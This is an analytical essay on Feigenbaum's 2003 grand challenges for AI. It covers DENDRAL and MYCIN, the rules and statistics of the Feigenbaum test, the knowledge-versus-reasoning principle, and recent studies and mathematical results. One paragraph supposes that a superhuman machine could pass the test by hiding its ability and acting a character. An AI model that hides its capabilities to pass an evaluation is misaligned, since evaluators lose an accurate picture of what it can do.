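# Feigenbaum's 2003 essay on grand challenges for computational intelligence

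## The essay and the expert systems research behind it

*Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* is a nine-page essay by the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, published in the *Journal of the ACM* in January 2003. It proposes three long-range goals for artificial intelligence, which Feigenbaum calls computational intelligence. The first is a machine that elite scientists cannot tell from a colleague when they question it about their own field. The second is a program that builds a large store of knowledge by reading textbooks, reducing the human work of encoding it about tenfold. The third is to distil a far larger store from the World Wide Web. All three goals rest on a claim that Feigenbaum drew from nearly forty years of work on expert systems, which are programs that tackle specialist problems with specialist knowledge. He claims that a machine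 performs like an expert mainly because of the amount of knowledge it holds about the field.

The issue marked the journal's fiftieth anniversary. Joseph Halpern, the editor-in-chief, opened it, eight former editors contributed short memoirs, and fifteen computer scientists then looked ahead. dblp's *Journal of the ACM, Volume 50, 2003* lists the contents. Stephen Cook wrote on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Tony Hoare proposed a "verifying compiler", a tool that would check programs for correctness. Butler Lampson wrote about getting computers to understand, John McCarthy about problems for the next 49 years, and Raj Reddy about three open problems in AI.

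Feigenbaum draws directly on a list of a dozen goals from Jim Gray, a database researcher. Gray wanted a machine that wins Turing's imitation game 30 percent of the time. In that game, a judge tries to tell a hidden machine from a hidden person by conversation. Gray also wanted a machine that reads, thinks and writes as well as a person. Feigenbaum took a compact version of the reading problem from Reddy, in which the machine reads a chapter of a textbook and answers the questions at the back. He concedes that his second challenge is not new. His proposal to test a machine for depth in one field, rather than breadth, as Turing's game does, is more his own.

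Feigenbaum was 66 when the essay came out and had been in AI almost from its beginning. In January 1956 he was one of six students in a seminar at the Carnegie Institute of Technology taught by Herbert Simon, who told the class that he and Allen Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. Simon meant the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. He gave the students a manual for an early IBM computer, and Feigenbaum recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007) that he read it all night and was hooked by morning. He wrote his doctorate under Simon on a computer model of how people learn, joined Stanford in 1965, shared the 1994 Turing Award (computing's highest honor) with Reddy, and retired in 2000. Nils Nilsson, who interviewed him for the oral history, introduced him as "the father of expert systems". By the time he wrote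 about expert systems in the 2003 essay, he had also co-founded two companies in that business, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge.

### Expert systems and DENDRAL

An expert system has two parts. The knowledge base holds facts and rules about a narrow field, with most rules in if–then form. The inference engine compares the "if" part of each rule with the facts of the case, adds the "then" part of any rule that matches as a new fact, and repeats until no new facts follow. Since the rules are separate from the engine, a specialist who disagrees with one can correct it without changing the rest of the program, and the program can justify an answer by listing the rules that led to it.

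DENDRAL, begun at Stanford in 1965, was one of the first programs of this kind, and perhaps the first. Its history here comes from *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993), a retrospective that Feigenbaum co-wrote. Feigenbaum wanted a scientific problem in which to study how people form hypotheses from data, instead of the puzzles and games that Newell and Simon were using. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested one from his work for NASA. A probe to Mars would carry a mass spectrometer, and Lederberg wanted a way to identify organic compounds that no library on Earth had catalogued.

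A mass spectrometer bombards a sample with electrons, which break its molecules into charged fragments, and then sorts the fragments by mass. It produces a spectrum, a row of peaks that each show a fragment's mass and abundance. The chemist has to work backward from the fragments to the molecule. This is hard because the same atoms can join in a great many ways and a single peak may come from several different breaks.

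A rule about ketones illustrates how an expert does it. A ketone has a carbon atom double-bonded to an oxygen atom, a unit of mass 28, with a carbon group on either side. The molecule tends to break next to this unit, sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other, so the unit can stay attached to either group. The masses of the two fragments that include the unit add up to the mass of the whole molecule plus 28, because the unit is counted twice. In simplified form, the rule is: *if* two peaks add up to the molecule's mass plus 28, *and* there are further peaks 28 below each of them, *then* the molecule probably contains a ketone group. Butanone, a common solvent, has mass 72. Its spectrum has peaks at 43 and 57, which add up to 100, or 72 + 28, and further peaks at 15 and 29. The rule therefore applies, and the program can discard every candidate structure without a ketone group.

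DENDRAL used such rules inside a three-stage procedure. According to Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum in *HEURISTIC DENDRAL*, its input was a spectrum and the compound's empirical formula, the count of each kind of atom. A planning program first applied the interpretive rules to the spectrum and listed substructures that the answer must or must not contain. A generator then produced every structure that fitted the formula and those lists, each exactly once. Finally, a testing program simulated the spectrometer to predict each candidate's spectrum and ranked the candidates by how well the prediction matched the real spectrum. In a demonstration of the generator alone, a chemist entered the formula C₁₂H₁₄O and nine other facts, including that the compound had a ketone group in a five-membered ring and no methyl groups. The program returned 47 possible structures.

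The program's early versions contained very little chemistry. For amino acids, the first family the team tried, the program only had to assume that every bond breaks, one at a time. That assumption failed on other families. Lederberg, who had supplied the first chemical knowledge himself, then arranged a demonstration for Carl Djerassi, a Stanford chemist and an authority on mass spectrometry. Djerassi saw that the program ran but that its chemistry was poor, and they began discussing what he knew that it lacked. He assigned members of his laboratory to help, and one of them, Alan Duffield, met almost daily with Bruce Buchanan of the computing side to turn expertise into rules. This practice was later called knowledge engineering.

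The team could not derive the rules from physics, because theory allows a laborious calculation of a known molecule's spectrum but no calculation of the molecule from its spectrum. They needed the judgment of people who read spectra for a living, and chemists had never fully written much of it down. Encoding this knowledge took thousands of hours. In the end, DENDRAL held roughly fifty rules for interpreting spectra, covering alcohols, ethers, ketones, several groups of steroids and other families, plus a good deal of knowledge about which structures are unstable.

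In the 2003 essay, Feigenbaum says expert systems are so named because they rival the best human experts in certain specific areas. Lindsay and colleagues made a more modest claim for DENDRAL in their 1993 retrospective. They rated the full program as equal to *non-expert* chemists on the families of compounds for which it had rules. They also note that the project never ran any single version on all its problems, so the evidence that added knowledge improved the program comes from a history of successive versions, not a controlled comparison. In an informal check of about a dozen published papers, the program often found other structures that fitted the published constraints, but the chemist's answer had been right in all but one case. Few chemists adopted the program. They could solve easy problems without it, and on the hardest ones it left too many candidates to be of help. By 1993 the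 complete package no longer ran.

Meta-DENDRAL, a companion project, used a program to infer rules so that people would not have to write them all. Given a set of molecules with known structures and their spectra, the program inferred which bonds break when a molecule contains a particular arrangement of atoms. It searched through possible patterns of breakage and kept those that the data supported. Its designers supplied the basic chemical concepts, and it did not invent others, but it did find new rules. In 1976 Buchanan, Feigenbaum, Lederberg, Djerassi and three co-authors published its rules for one family of organic molecules in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society*. Feigenbaum stresses in the essay that the paper appeared there as a contribution to the theory of mass spectrometry. It also matters to him that chemists could read and dispute the rules, because most later research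 on machine learning turned to statistics.

### Partial intelligence

The essay begins with the meaning of the word "intelligent". For Feigenbaum, it refers to people thinking, which covers a large collection of human behaviors, and calling an animal or a computer intelligent compares it with people in those behaviors. He follows Turing in comparing behavior rather than mechanism. Computers are unlike brains, but by this principle we should call a computer intelligent if it does the same things that lead us to call a person intelligent.

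Feigenbaum objects that Turing's game makes the judge fuse the many dimensions of human intelligence into a single verdict on humanness. He asks the reader to imagine a machine as good as Einstein at creating physical theories but severely lacking in ordinary language. It would fail Turing's test within minutes, yet nobody would call it a minor achievement. He argues that a scientific field cannot wait until it can do everything at once. It should study the dimensions more or less separately and be satisfied "for a long time to come" with partial intelligence, meaning high ability on some dimensions without the breadth of a person. He illustrates what the dimensions might be with a list from the psychologist Dedre Gentner, which includes drawing abstractions from particulars, reasoning by analogy, checking two representations for consistency, and inventing terms for relations as well as for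 things.

This research strategy seems sound, and most of AI was already following it, but Feigenbaum's own examples suggest that the dimensions may not be as separable as it requires. He reports that computational linguists had superb models of grammar by 2003 but lagged on meaning. Vision programs did excellent work in specific situations, and some exceeded human sight because their sensors covered more of the spectrum, but they lacked broad knowledge of objects and contexts. So although the two fields had divided the problem between them, both were held back by much the same lack of general knowledge about the world. Feigenbaum later told a story about himself with a similar moral in the Computer History Museum's *Edward Feigenbaum* (2007), an interview by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. Before a trip to the Soviet Union, he hired a graduate student to teach him Russian. The student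 taught him the rules of grammar, and Feigenbaum arrived able to "say nothing perfectly".

Lindsay and colleagues argue that each field needs its own specialized way of representing knowledge. The diagrams of atoms and bonds that DENDRAL was built around, they say, would be useless for chess or for understanding speech. If they are right, expert systems from many fields would not combine into one broad intelligence, however good each one was.

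### Expert systems by 2003

Feigenbaum places expert systems in a line of programs that had matched or beaten people at hard tasks. In the decade or so before DENDRAL, Herbert Gelernter's geometry program outscored thousands of high-school students on a standardized test, and Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat one of the best players in the United States. Decades later, a computer defeated the world chess champion. In Feigenbaum's view, expert systems differed because they worked in real fields such as medicine, engineering and manufacturing, where competence depends on a large body of knowledge. He writes that people had built tens of thousands of them and that some performed at a world-class level. NATO's air operations center made important use of one during the Bosnian campaign, and two others became the basis of successful companies in manufacturing planning. He says none would pass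 Turing's test, because they lacked breadth and had little flexibility in dealing with people.

Feigenbaum calls each of these systems an experiment on the path to human-level problem solving, which is a generous description. He cites no source for the number of systems or for the comparisons with human performance, and a count of systems is weak evidence without a record of how many failed.

The essay also leaves out what had happened to the expert systems market. The industry boomed in the 1980s. Two-thirds of the Fortune 500 companies used expert systems, Japan launched a national program to build computers for them, and vendors sold costly specialized workstations to run them. Cheap personal computers then undercut the workstations. Companies also found that experts had little time for knowledge engineers and that large rule sets were hard to maintain and to connect with existing databases.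 During the 1990s the term largely dropped out of commercial use. Some observers concluded that the technology had failed to deliver what it promised. Others held that it had succeeded but was no longer called "expert systems", because by the early 2000s firms such as SAP and Oracle were building rule engines into ordinary business software. Both accounts are partly right, but neither describes expert systems as progressing toward general intelligence.

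Feigenbaum still closes the essay by calling computational intelligence the "manifest destiny" of computer science, a phrase he remembered from school lessons on the westward expansion of the United States. He adds that he holds no professional belief more strongly. The only reason he gives is that the concepts and methods of computer science are more central to understanding intelligence than those of any other science. Even if that is true, computer science can be indispensable to AI without AI being its purpose. Six of the other fourteen contributors to the anniversary issue posed problems about what computers can compute and how fast, which would be worth solving even if nobody ever built a thinking machine.

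## The Feigenbaum test: rules, meaning and results

Feigenbaum's first challenge is a test of partial intelligence, set up as a game that a machine could win. He named it the Feigenbaum test to avoid "polluting Turing's legacy" with a revision of Turing's test, and later writers have kept the name.

The organizers choose three fields of natural science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology, though they may choose up to ten. The two players in each field are a computer and a member of the US National Academies, which elect the country's leading scientists, engineers and physicians. Another member from the same field is the judge and does not know which player is which. The judge poses problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague, and then says which player is the computer. The organizers can repeat the game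 with new pairs of members to improve the statistics. The computer succeeds if the judge in one of the three fields cannot identify it better than chance.

The organizers may also limit the conversation to the technical language of the field, so that a machine with poor everyday English, like the imaginary Einstein machine, does not fail for that reason.

Feigenbaum thought that a machine would need a huge store of knowledge about human life to win Turing's broader game, and he called building one a "Very Grand Challenge". Depth of reasoning seemed more manageable to him, but it is an odd target for someone who held that knowledge matters far more than reasoning.

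Feigenbaum says his criterion for success refers to Gray's 30 percent, but the two work differently. A machine would meet Gray's goal against a judge who was right in 70 percent of games. Under Feigenbaum's rule, the same judge would defeat it, given enough rounds, because 70 percent is well above chance. But his rule lets a machine fail completely in two fields if it passes in the third.

Large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, have since passed the ordinary Turing test with lay judges. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments with nearly 500 undergraduates and online participants. Each judge chatted by text with a person and a program at the same time, for five minutes or, in a replication, 15, and then chose the one they thought was human. Judges chose GPT-4.5 in 73 percent of games when the researchers had told it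 to play a particular character, and in 36 percent without that instruction. Both figures exceed Gray's 30 percent, though that bar was not very high, since ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, managed 23 percent. According to Ben Bergen, one of the researchers, the models won by making humanlike mistakes rather than by displaying knowledge. Feigenbaum had expected the game to require enormous knowledge, but a short chat with a stranger evidently takes much less.

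### How many rounds?

Feigenbaum does not say how many rounds to play or how often a judge must be right to count as reliable, though the result can depend almost entirely on those two choices.

Suppose that judges in every field can tell the machine from the scientist 80 percent of the time, and that "reliably" has its usual statistical meaning, that guessing would produce a score as high as theirs less than 5 percent of the time. With five rounds in a field, the judges need a perfect score, because guessing produces five correct answers about 3 percent of the time but four or more about 19 percent of the time. Judges who are right 80 percent of the time get a perfect score with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The machine fails only if this happens in all three fields, which it does about 4 percent of the time. The machine therefore passes about 96 percent of the time, even though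 the judges can usually identify it.

| Rounds in each field | Correct choices needed | Chance that a field's judges get there | Chance that the machine passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | no score is enough | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 5 | 33% | 96% |
| 20 | 15 | 80% | 48% |
| 50 | 32 | over 99% | about 1% |

With only four rounds, no machine could fail the test. A judge who guessed would get a perfect score one time in 16, which is above the 5 percent threshold, so even a machine that answered every question with "yes" would pass.

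The test's errors almost all favor the machine. If judges cannot tell the machine from a scientist, it fails a 20-round test only about once in 100,000 attempts, because the judges in all three fields would have to get lucky. Playing more rounds would reduce the errors, but 50 rounds in three fields would take 300 Academy members if every round used a new pair. The organizers could also put the burden of proof on the machine by setting a maximum accuracy for the judges, say 60 percent, and passing the machine only if the results showed with confidence that the judges were below it.

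### Impostors, imitation and machines that are too good

Laufer (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence in Humans*, replaces the computer in Feigenbaum's game with a human impostor who has learned to answer as an expert would, without understanding the subject. Laufer, who is mainly concerned with students who train for exams, thinks such a person could be quite hard to catch. But he answers most of this objection himself, saying that a judge who goes conceptually deeper with each question will in most cases soon find out how much somebody understands, although a person with perfect recall and years of reading might hold out for a long time. Feigenbaum's judge can question this way, and can also pose a new problem whose answer is in no book. An impostor who solved enough of those would have the ability the judge was looking for. One could still ask whether the impostor understood anything, but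 Feigenbaum, like Turing, set out to judge behavior, not mechanism.

A harder objection to answer is that the test measures imitation rather than quality. A machine could do excellent science and still be identified by its style. In *A Human-Centric Assessment Framework for AI*, Saralajew, Shaker and colleagues (2022) adapt Feigenbaum's test by having a lead expert set tasks, each of which goes at random to either a human expert or an AI system. The lead expert accepts or rejects each solution without knowing that an AI is involved. If the system's solutions are accepted about as often as the human's, it performs like an expert. If they are accepted much more often, it is superhuman, a result that Feigenbaum's test cannot record.

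Stanford researchers had run a similar comparison in the 1970s on MYCIN, an expert system that recommended antibiotics. Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested it on ten difficult cases of meningitis and reported the results in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979), published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. For each case they gathered ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had received, and one each from five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions judged the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer. They rated 65 percent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for the five Stanford specialists.

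The full scores are in Yu, Fagan and colleagues' *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, an edited version of the same paper. MYCIN received 52 favorable ratings out of 80 and the best specialist received 50, a difference far too small to rank them on ten cases. The student received only 24, so the judges could tell good prescriptions from bad. MYCIN and three of the five specialists never missed a treatable infection. Feigenbaum's essay lacked this kind of evidence. The MYCIN evaluation would not count as a run of his test, because the judges rated written prescriptions and could not question anyone. Its design is better than his in one respect, since judges who do not know that a machine is involved cannot be prejudiced against it.

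Feigenbaum concedes that a machine far better than any scientist would be easy to recognize, and so would fail the test. It could pass by hiding its ability. GPT-4.5 roughly doubled its success in the ordinary Turing test by playing a character, and Feigenbaum's rules don't forbid the same trick. But then the judge would partly be testing how well the machine can act. The test makes most sense as the milestone he intended, on the way to machines that surpass people, and is no use for measuring machines that already do.

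### Blind comparisons judged by experts

In several recent experiments, people with training in a field were asked to tell AI work from human work. The judges saw only finished texts, so they could not ask follow-up questions, and neither the judges nor the authors were chosen for being members of a National Academy.

CaBot, a medical system, came out best. It imitates the physicians who reason aloud through a difficult case in a series that the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published since 1923. It runs on a reasoning model, which is a language model trained further to work through long chains of steps before it answers. For each case, CaBot retrieves two similar past cases as examples, searches about 1.6 million abstracts of medical papers, and writes a discussion of the possible diagnoses. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci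 and colleagues (2025) gave five specialists in internal medicine two discussions of each of 31 cases, one by CaBot and one by the original physician. The specialists named the source correctly for only 16 of the 62 texts, or 26 percent, with one "unsure" counted as wrong.

The physicians were wrong about three times in four about which text was human and which was CaBot's. Guessing would have made them right about half the time, so the figures suggest that they noticed a real difference and read it backward, although Buckley and colleagues conclude that they could not distinguish the two kinds of text. Because the texts came in pairs, the 62 answers may amount to only 31 independent ones, but even then guessing would produce a score this low only about once in 200 tries. One physician thought that a text by CaBot had "human speech patterns" and that the human's had "AI speech patterns".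 The physicians also rated CaBot's discussions higher for the overall quality of the diagnosis, the reasons given and the citations, so perhaps they assumed that the better text must be the human one.

CaBot would pass by Feigenbaum's criterion, since the judges did not beat chance. But if someone had told them the right answers to the first few cases, they might have reversed their later guesses and done well. So might the judges who took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 percent of games.

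Astrophysicists were much better at spotting AI work, but they rated it about as highly as human work. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI plans for eight research projects. For each project, a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan, and three language models from mid-2025 wrote one each. Four senior researchers, all co-authors of the paper, judged the 32 plans blind. They correctly identified 79 percent of the AI plans and 72 percent of the human ones. On a five-point quality scale, they gave the AI plans an average of 3.51 and the human plans 3.52.

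The reviewers' reasons show that judging whether a plan looks human is different from judging its quality. They suspected AI when a plan looked "too clean", cited no papers or had a timetable in round numbers. They suspected a human when they saw citations, the first person or odd jargon such as "donuts" and "blobs". Some clues concerned the science, including irrelevant methods and unrealistic schedules, but many were stylistic, and a better prompt might have removed them. The reviewers' accuracy was about 75 percent if the two kinds of plan count equally, close to the 80 percent in the calculation above. Against judges as accurate as these reviewers, a machine would still pass a 20-round Feigenbaum test about three times in four. Since the models were already a year old when the paper appeared, and each wrote its plan in a single attempt, the result is weak evidence of what the best AI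 could do by late 2026.

Rewriting all the texts in the same style removes some of these clues. Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026) did this in *Human or Machine?* with exam and homework problems in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. They collected problems from professors at five American universities, had the language model GPT-5 write others, and used another model to rewrite them all in one style. Then 67 students who knew the subject, about half of them doctoral students in economics, each labeled 40 problems as human or machine, earning 50 cents for every correct answer. On average they were right 50.9 percent of the time, and their individual scores looked like the results of guessing.

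Taken together, the students' answers were still slightly better than chance. Golub and colleagues pooled all 2,680 labels and compared them with thousands of possible answer keys in which the sources were assigned at random. Only 1.4 percent of the random keys matched the labels as well as the true key did. The advantage came from the students who had seen solutions alongside the problems. When these students felt at least fairly confident, they were right 53.4 percent of the time. A statistical program using nine simple features, such as word counts, was right 67 to 70 percent of the time. Its most useful feature was the length of the solution relative to the problem, because professors tended to write problems that needed more reasoning for each line of setup.

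The rules of the Feigenbaum test have another gap. Feigenbaum describes success as one judge failing to choose reliably, but he also wants different judges in different rounds. If each judge plays only once or twice, the organizers can't show that any one judge is reliable, so they have to pool the results within each field. With enough rounds, a machine can then fail even if no single expert could recognize it. That seems too harsh for a test of whether a machine can pass as a colleague. Scientists differ from each other by more than one or two percentage points, though a difference that small may matter to somebody studying how AI changes exams.

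### The ultraintelligent computer

Feigenbaum set a harder goal beyond his own test: the ultraintelligent computer, a machine that surpasses people in all intellectual work. The term comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the Second World War. Feigenbaum says such a machine would differ from an elite scientist by offering solutions and theories that no human had reached. These would have to be plausible and "rigorous upon explanation", and either correct or interesting enough to test by experiment. He guessed that if the field seriously attacked the problems behind his test, the journal's 100th-anniversary issue, due around 2053, could publish some of these results.

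In 2026, AI produced mathematical results that fit much of this description. In May, the AI company OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a carefully scaled square grid gives somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better than the grid. If the maximum number of pairs is written as a power of *n*, the exponent would have to approach 1 as *n* increased. The model found arrangements for which the exponent stays above 1, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that it can be at least 1.014. OpenAI was testing the general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and outside mathematicians checked its proof.

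The method came from algebraic number theory, which few people expected to be relevant to this problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* adds that the tools already existed and only their use on this problem was new. Several experts said that proving Erdős right would have been a richer achievement, because it would probably have needed new ideas. But Feigenbaum asked for new results, not new tools, and human mathematicians also solve famous problems with methods from other areas.

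In July a counterexample settled most of the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that send each point of a space to another point by polynomial formulas. According to the conjecture, such a map must be reversible as a whole if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, a condition that makes the map reversible near every point. The mathematician Terence Tao gives the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. It is a map of three-dimensional space whose determinant is always −2, but it can't be reversed because it sends three different points to the same place. A short calculation confirms this, but Tao thought it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would find the formula, because more than a thousand terms have to cancel. The two-dimensional case is still open.

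People contributed to this discovery too. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the example by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced it and credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the map. In November, Alpöge and Claude went on to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem about prime numbers. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and argues that the AI could not have done it alone. On that account, the proof came from a partnership and not from an ultraintelligent computer. The unit distance result is better evidence of what a machine can do by itself.

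Even so, Feigenbaum's criterion is weaker than Good's idea. Research consists of finding things that no human has found before, and every member of a National Academy has presumably done it. It would distinguish a machine from them only if the machine did it much more often, or on demand while the judge was asking questions. A few results in mathematics also do not show that a machine surpasses people in all intellectual work, especially in experimental science, where a new theory may take years to test. But Feigenbaum guessed only that a journal would be able to publish some such results by about 2053, and by that standard his guess was more than 25 years too late.

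The Riemann proof meets one part of Feigenbaum's description in a way he may not have expected. It runs to 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within a day, after dozens of people compiled the code and several independent programs checked it. The proof is as rigorous as a proof can be, but mathematicians have yet to explain the new ideas in it, whereas Feigenbaum, who pictured a judge asking a machine to explain its theories, had assumed that the explanation would come first.

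## The argument that knowledge matters more than reasoning

Two of Feigenbaum's three challenges are about acquiring knowledge, because he thought the importance of knowledge was the main lesson of expert systems. He writes that a machine must have extensive knowledge of a field to perform at a high level on hard intellectual tasks, and that the importance of elegant reasoning methods "pales in comparison". He calls this "almost a principle of AI", and other researchers call it the knowledge principle.

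Feigenbaum defines knowledge broadly. It includes the terms for things in a field, descriptions of those things and the relations between them, abstractions, basic data, symbolic models of how processes work, many remembered cases, analogies, and heuristics for good guessing. In this sense, a physician's knowledge includes the dose of a drug, a rough model of how the heart pumps, the memory of a patient with similar symptoms, and the habit of suspecting common illnesses before rare ones.

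The argument for the principle has four steps:

1. Every expert system is an experiment on what expert performance requires.
2. The systems that performed well had extensive knowledge of their fields.
3. Simple inference was enough to apply that knowledge.
4. The knowledge base is therefore the central part of an intelligent machine, and building it is the engineering bottleneck.

To test whether knowledge matters more than reasoning, these experiments would have needed to improve the reasoning while keeping the knowledge fixed, and the essay describes no attempt to do so. Builders also tended to choose problems that a simple inference engine could handle. One of Feigenbaum's own examples, the chess program that beat the world champion, supports the opposite view. In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the transcript of a meeting of the field's pioneers, Brad Allen of the expert systems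 company Inference says the program combined rules with "really powerful search".

The claim about the bottleneck is easier to defend. DENDRAL's knowledge of chemistry took thousands of hours to encode, and each new field needed its own body of knowledge. But knowledge could take the most work to build without being what matters most. Feigenbaum also thought that AI had an "overabundance" of reasoning methods that nobody had adequately tested, which suggests the more modest argument that another year of work on knowledge would have achieved more than another year of work on reasoning. That may well have been true in 2003, but it could stop being true once knowledge became easy to acquire.

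The essay also does not distinguish between three claims: that knowledge is necessary for expert performance, that it matters more than reasoning, and that it has to be symbolic, or made up of explicit terms and rules that a person can read. The first claim could be true even if the other two are false. For example, a machine might need a great deal of knowledge, hold it in a form that nobody can read, and still gain most from better reasoning.

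### The hospital example

Feigenbaum illustrates the principle with the view from his window. He could see Stanford's mathematics department, which had some of the world's most powerful reasoners, on one side and the medical school on the other. In a medical emergency, he would want his colleagues to rush him to the medical school. The doctors would need only simple reasoning to apply what they knew, while the mathematicians' reasoning would be almost useless.

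The example shows that knowledge is necessary, but not that it matters more than reasoning, because it compares mathematicians who know almost no medicine with doctors who can also reason well. A doctor who had memorized every textbook but could not reason would be dangerous too. An emergency also favors knowledge, since there is little time to think and the doctors have probably treated similar cases.

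If Feigenbaum instead needed somebody to prove a theorem, the doctors would be about as useless as the mathematicians were in the emergency. He could claim this as further support for his argument, because the doctors don't know the definitions, earlier theorems and standard techniques. But it also looks like evidence for the importance of reasoning. Both examples show that expertise in one field does little for another, but neither separates the effect of knowledge from that of reasoning, because the two groups differ in both.

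A more informative comparison would be between two mathematicians who have read the same books, one of whom is much better at proving theorems. Feigenbaum could reply that the better one remembers more cases and has better heuristics, which count as knowledge under his definition. But if everything that makes someone good at mathematics counts as knowledge, no evidence could show that reasoning matters more.

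Researchers at UC Santa Cruz, Stanford and Tongji University ran something close to a controlled version of the hospital example in *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025). They gave two versions of the same small language model the same medical training. One version had previously been trained on reasoning, mostly about mathematics and code, from DeepSeek-R1, a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. That version averaged 38.1 percent on five medical benchmarks, compared with 52.8 percent for the other. Its skill in mathematics didn't help it in medicine and may have hurt it. The researchers suspect that the new medical knowledge conflicted with what the model had already learned.

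### What the Feigenbaum test measures

The Feigenbaum test is meant to measure depth of reasoning, which fits awkwardly with the principle that knowledge matters more than reasoning. Feigenbaum says that this depth "distinguishes the Einstein from you and me", and he considers it a manageable target because computer scientists are better at reasoning than at building knowledge bases. Yet when he introduces his second challenge, he says that if a machine excels in the test, it will be largely because of its knowledge of the field.

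Both statements can be true if the judge observes good reasoning and knowledge produces it. A race measures speed, even if training explains most of the difference between the runners. On this reading, a machine reasons deeply about astrophysics because it knows so much astrophysics, and limiting the test to one field makes the necessary knowledge small enough to collect. But then skill with reasoning methods would not help much in building a machine that passes, and that skill was Feigenbaum's reason for calling the test manageable. Einstein is also a strange example, because other physicists in 1905 knew much the same physics, and the amount he knew can hardly have set him apart.

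### Reasoning without the facts

The experiment missing from the essay is easier to run with language models, because the same model can answer a question after a little reasoning or a lot. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this for medicine in *m1*. They used two versions of Qwen2.5, a general-purpose model, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, the numerical weights that store what a model has learned. From about 196,000 medical questions, they kept those that both versions got wrong. They had DeepSeek-R1 reason through these questions, saved the roughly 23,000 cases in which it reached the right answer, and trained the models to imitate its reasoning. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on ten sets of medical questions.

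| Model | Before training | After 1,000 examples | After 23,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 51.3 | 57.8 | 60.3 |
| 32 billion parameters | 60.7 | 68.2 | – |

Accuracy improved as the researchers let the models reason for longer, up to about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Beyond that, the gains faded and performance sometimes fell. The researchers also made models continue reasoning by replacing their stop signal with the word "Wait". This can help in mathematics, but here it made little difference and sometimes turned correct answers into wrong ones. One question asked which structure stops a girl's kidneys from rising to their normal position when they are fused at the lower end. The model correctly chose the inferior mesenteric artery, but when made to continue, it produced some false anatomy and changed its answer. On another question, the small model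 with 1,000 training examples reasoned the longest and still failed because it lacked the fact that the anterior ethmoidal artery belongs to the internal carotid. The other two trained models had this fact and answered after brief reasoning.

Huang and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge was the bottleneck. The scores fit that view, since the large model scored slightly higher before training than the small one did after all of it. But large models usually both know more and reason better, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of knowledge. The thousand examples also raised the scores by about 6 to 8 points, though so few examples can teach only a tiny part of medicine.

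There is a simple reason why more reasoning can't replace a missing fact. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, consider arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday, which nobody can work out from the question. Let *A* be the true answer, *M* the trained model and *R* its response after any amount of reasoning without outside sources. The response can depend on the truth only through the model, so

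I(*A*; *R*) ≤ I(*A*; *M*),

where I(*X*; *Y*) is the amount of information that *Y* carries about *X*. Reasoning can bring out what the model knows about the birthday, but it can't add to it.

Zhao and colleagues found much the same when they gave factual questions to 14 reasoning models. OpenAI's o4-mini produced over eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy almost didn't change. Longer reasoning also made some models more willing to guess. One model went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, and was wrong.

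This argument shows that knowledge is necessary wherever facts are arbitrary. Mathematics is the opposite case, because theorems follow from the axioms and definitions, and the hard part is deriving them. Most fields lie in between. Feigenbaum based his principle largely on fields like DENDRAL's, where knowledge is hard to derive, and the principle is much less convincing for fields where an expert can work most things out.

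Medicine contains both kinds of problem. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to sort questions from 11 medical benchmarks. It agreed with expert labels about 81 percent of the time. Only 32.8 percent of the questions depended heavily on reasoning. A typical knowledge question asks which element causes a certain disease in livestock. A typical reasoning question describes a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a tractor and has contracted pupils. The reader has to suspect pesticide poisoning before choosing a treatment.

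Feigenbaum would probably have expected most of the questions to test knowledge. But the models did worse on the reasoning questions. For example, o4-mini scored 77.0 percent on knowledge and 68.9 percent on reasoning. The division between the two types is rough, since the mechanic's case also requires knowing what pesticides do to the pupils. Question length alone also predicted the label 72 percent of the time.

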